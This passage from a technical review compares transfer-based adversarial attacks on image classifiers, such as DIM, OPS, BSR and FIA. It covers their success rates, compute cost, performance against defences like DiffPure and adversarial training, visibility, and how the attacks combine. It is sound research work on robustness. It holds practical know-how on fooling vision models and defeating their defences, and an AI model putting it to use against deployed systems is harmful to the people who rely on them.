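If the families are this similar, the number of gradients each attack uses matters even more when comparing scores. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier papers had tested their own attack with many copies of the input and the older attack with only one. For examples made on Inception-v3 and tested on ResNet-50, DIM reaches 76.46% and variance tuning 68.62% when both use 20 copies. DIM with one copy reaches only 65.38%, so comparing that score with variance tuning at 20 copies reverses the ranking.

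The ranking also favours DIM in the main results, where every augmentation uses five copies per step for 50 steps on ResNet-50. The diversity score in the table is the average change in the predicted class's logit caused by the transformation.

| Attack | Diversity score | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 0.23 | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TIM | 0.0017 | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
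| SIM | 0.00039 | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Variance tuning | 0.000091 | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix | −0.035 | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's first place and Admix's last place to the methods' diversity. But their diversity score is a doubtful measure because it averages signed changes in the logit. A transformation that raised the logit by 5 on half the copies and lowered it by 5 on the other half would score zero. In absolute terms, Admix changes the logit about 20 times as much as TIM. Variance tuning has a score close to zero and comes second on both Inception-v3 and ViT.

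Wang and colleagues rank Admix above DIM, with averages of 53.0% and 45.6% over the 12 targets, while Zhao and colleagues find the opposite. The results probably differ because Zhao and colleagues tested only Admix's core technique, whereas the original Admix mixes in several images and also scales each mixture, as SIM does. Admix as published is thus better than DIM as published, but mixing in other images seems to be its least useful part.

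### Scores across the families, and what they cost

The table below lists the best attacks of each family in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, along with the older augmentations. Every attack uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and only the printed average includes results on that model.

| Attack | Family | Printed average | All 12 targets | 7 undefended targets | 5 defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
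| OPS | Augmentation | 91.2% | 90.4% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| MEF | Gradient | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| L2T | Augmentation | 76.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| DeCoWA | Augmentation | 74.4% | 72.9% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| BSR | Augmentation | 74.0% | 71.9% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| BFA | Feature | 71.6% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 52.3% |
| Admix | Augmentation | 56.6% | 53.0% | 61.1% | 41.7% |
| DIM | Augmentation | 49.6% | 45.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
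| SIM | Augmentation | 47.9% | 43.5% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
| TIM | Augmentation | 38.8% | 33.9% | 31.1% | 37.7% |

OPS, an input augmentation, is far ahead of every other method in the table, but without it neither group would clearly lead. MEF, which searches for flat regions, beats every augmentation except OPS, and BFA is only 3 points behind BSR.

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing results across categories. They observe that augmentation attacks often beat gradient methods, and that several augmentation papers used gradient methods as baselines, which they consider unfair. An augmentation with 20 copies will almost certainly beat a momentum attack with one gradient, so the result is weak evidence of how good the transformation is. Many later augmentations don't beat DEM (68.1%), an early extension of DIM that averages over several resized copies.

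The benchmark's results tables don't report how much computation each method needs. Liang and colleagues measured running times for ten steps on one graphics card, and the last column averages their success rates on seven other models.

| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 73.8% |
| PIA | 20 | 0.74 | 80.5% |
| SIA | 20 | 0.82 | 72.6% |
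| PIA-Mix | 20 | 0.96 | 83.5% |
| SID | 20 | 1.22 | 79.7% |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 92.2% |
| L2T | up to 225 | 8.13 | 89.5% |

(SIA, from 2023, divides the image into blocks and gives each block its own random transformation.)

OPS takes more than six times as long as PIA-Mix and gains about 9 points. Experiments by Guo, Liu and colleagues, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, show more clearly how much of its lead comes from the number of samples. OPS's success rate on ViT was 58.7% with 26 gradients per step, 71.2% with 101 and 76.3% with 901 (9,010 gradients per image). DeCoWA scored 56.1% in the same test, only slightly below OPS at its default setting. When computation is limited, OPS does worse than DIM and DEM for the same running time. Guo, Liu and colleagues attribute this to OPS's pool of operators, because most of them work less well than DIM's and a small sample often misses DIM's.

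OPS's 91.2% in the benchmark may come from a computationally intensive setting. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, OPS fools ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark but 79.5% in tests by Liang and colleagues, who used 200 copies. An easier target can't explain the difference, because L2T scores lower in the benchmark (63.2%) than in those tests (73.6%).

BSR and GRA allow a fairer comparison between augmentation and gradient methods if the benchmark gave BSR its usual 20 copies, since GRA computes 21 gradients per step. BSR has a higher success rate on the undefended targets (84.5% to 71.7%), while GRA's is slightly higher on the defences (56.6% to 54.3%). With similar computation, shuffling blocks therefore seems to help more than adding noise, but only against undefended models.

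Feature attacks can require much less computation. For a ten-step run, FIA needs 40 partial backward passes, while BSR needs 200 full ones. In the 50-step evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, FIA needed 80 partial passes and DIM needed 250 full ones. DIM was ahead by about 2 points on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but FIA led by 19 points on Inception-v3 and 25 on ViT. FIA's low scores in the benchmark conflict with these results, so whether it has an advantage over DIM depends on which of the two disputed sets of results is right.

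Whether PGN or SIA scores higher also varies between papers and surrogates. PGN, which penalises the gradient at random neighbours, computes 40 gradients per step, twice as many as SIA. On undefended targets, Guo, Liu and colleagues found SIA ahead by 75.9% to 62.0% with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and in the benchmark SIA leads by 81.0% to 75.7% with ResNet-50. Mi and colleagues, also using ResNet-50, found PGN ahead by 75.0% to 69.7%, but with ViT-B they found SIA ahead by 84.6% to 82.1%. A lead of a few points in any one paper is therefore weak evidence that one family is better than the other.

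### Defended models

Defences can reverse the order. Two of these papers include results for an Inception-v3 adversarially trained with an ensemble of four models, an older type of defence. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Guo, Liu and colleagues report 87.4% for SIA and 68.2% for PGN. With ResNet-50, Mi and colleagues report 60.5% for SIA and 76.3% for PGN. Both used a budget of 16 and ten steps. The surrogates and images differ, and either could matter, but neither result justifies claiming that one family generally works better against defences.

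The most effective attack also depends on the defence. The figures below come from the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, and the row for clean images gives each defended model's error rate without an attack. NRP is a network trained to remove perturbations, and PubDef is a model trained against examples from 24 public models.

| | NRP | DiffPure | Adversarial training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
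| Clean images | 9.8% | 8.3% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| Plain iterated attack | 78.9% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 48.7% |
| DIM | 81.4% | 16.1% | 22.9% | 85.5% |
| FIA | 71.6% | 28.5% | 25.1% | 92.6% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that a defence overfits the kind of perturbation used to build it. NRP was trained on smooth perturbations with a recognisable pattern, so it removes those well but fine-grained ones badly. DiffPure is instead weak against smooth perturbations. FIA does better than DIM against DiffPure and worse against NRP, which would fit this argument if FIA's perturbations are smoother than DIM's.

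Strong adversarial training resists nearly all of these attacks, including the newest augmentations. Liang and colleagues tested PIA-Mix against one such model and reported a success rate of 43.5%, compared with 40.9% for BSR. OPS is the exception, fooling the adversarially trained model in the benchmark on 60.9% of images, compared with 50.5% for DeCoWA, the next best augmentation. Its lead is larger against DiffPure, at 88.9% compared with 46.5% for the next best augmentation.

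Averaging over many resized and moved copies may cancel the fine detail in the gradient and leave a smooth perturbation that DiffPure can't remove. This would be easy to check by comparing how much of the OPS and BSR perturbations consists of coarse patterns. If the OPS perturbation is smooth, NRP should resist OPS better than it resists other attacks, but OPS fools it on 92.5% of images, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation.

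### Visibility

A fair comparison should also consider how much each attack damages the image. Zhao and colleagues measured this in several ways, and which attack is the most visible depends on the measure. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel, calculated from their signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS estimates how different two images look to a person. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares feature statistics of the original and altered image sets. Lower values mean less visible changes in every column except the last.

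| Attack | Typical change per pixel | LPIPS | FID | Success on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterated attack | 10.0 | 0.175 | 33.8 | 43.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.290 | 47.6 | 55.8% |
| DIM | 10.2 | 0.176 | 66.1 | 69.8% |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.225 | 139.5 | 88.4% |

By FID, momentum's perturbations are less visible than DIM's, and FIA's are by far the most visible. By LPIPS and pixel change, momentum's perturbations are the most visible, and DIM's are no more visible than the plain attack's.

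FID is probably misleading here. It uses features from an Inception network, so an attack that transfers well to Inception-v3 will disturb those features and raise the FID whether or not the changes are visible to a person. In the table, FID rises with the success rate on Inception-v3. LPIPS also uses a neural network's features, but its ranking agrees with that of the simple pixel measure.

MI-FGSM uses most of its pixel budget of 16 and the plain attack uses much less, which supports the suspicion that part of momentum's gain comes from a larger perturbation. DIM transfers better than MI-FGSM with a change about 30% smaller, so a larger perturbation can't explain its advantage. Zhao and colleagues ran DIM without momentum, however, and the result holds only for that version. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues combines augmentations with momentum, so their perturbations are presumably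 more visible.

### Combining the families

An attacker can combine augmentation with the other families of methods, because augmentation changes the image while the others change the gradient or the loss. Mi and colleagues added LPAA to four augmentations, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages below cover eight target models, six ordinary and two adversarially trained. LPAA alone averages 79.4% on these targets.

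| Augmentation | Alone | With LPAA | Gain over LPAA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 40.2% | 85.2% | 5.8 points |
| TIM | 27.8% | 80.3% | 0.9 points |
| SIM | 37.1% | 88.0% | 8.6 points |
| Admix | 42.3% | 89.7% | 10.3 points |

Mi and colleagues emphasise the improvement of nearly 50 points over each augmentation alone, but most of that gain comes from LPAA itself. The last column better measures how well the families complement each other, and it shows a moderate benefit for every augmentation except TIM. SIM and Admix normally use several scaled copies, so combining them with LPAA may also require several times as many gradients as LPAA alone.

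Augmentations also combine with one another. Adding DIM and TIM to BSR raised the average on the seven targets of Liang and colleagues from 73.8% to 78.5%, and adding them to PIA-Mix raised it from 83.5% to 86.1%. Including PIA in the pool of operators that OPS draws from raised the average from 92.2% to 93.3% and took hardly any extra time. The gains are smaller when the starting average is higher, partly because several of these targets are already near 100%.

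Evidence on feature attacks is thinner. The NAA experiments combined NAA and FIA with augmentation, and NAA kept its lead against defended models. Zhao and colleagues likewise observed, more generally, that the ranking of attacks within a family stays largely the same after adding a technique from another family. They therefore advise combining the best attack from each family, rather than the newest. Wang and colleagues do not include combinations in their benchmark.

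*The Power of Decaying Steps* (February 2026) combines OPS's sampling with a new rule for using the averaged gradient, which replaces the sign step. Taking the sign of the momentum $m$ at a pixel is the same as dividing it by $|m|$. The new rule instead multiplies $m$ by the smallest value that $1/|m|$ has had so far at that pixel, capped at 1. If the momentum at a pixel peaks at 4 and later falls to 1, the sign step still moves the pixel by the full amount, while the new rule moves it by a quarter of that. Pixels on which the transformed copies stop agreeing therefore settle down, whereas the sign step would keep moving them back and forth.
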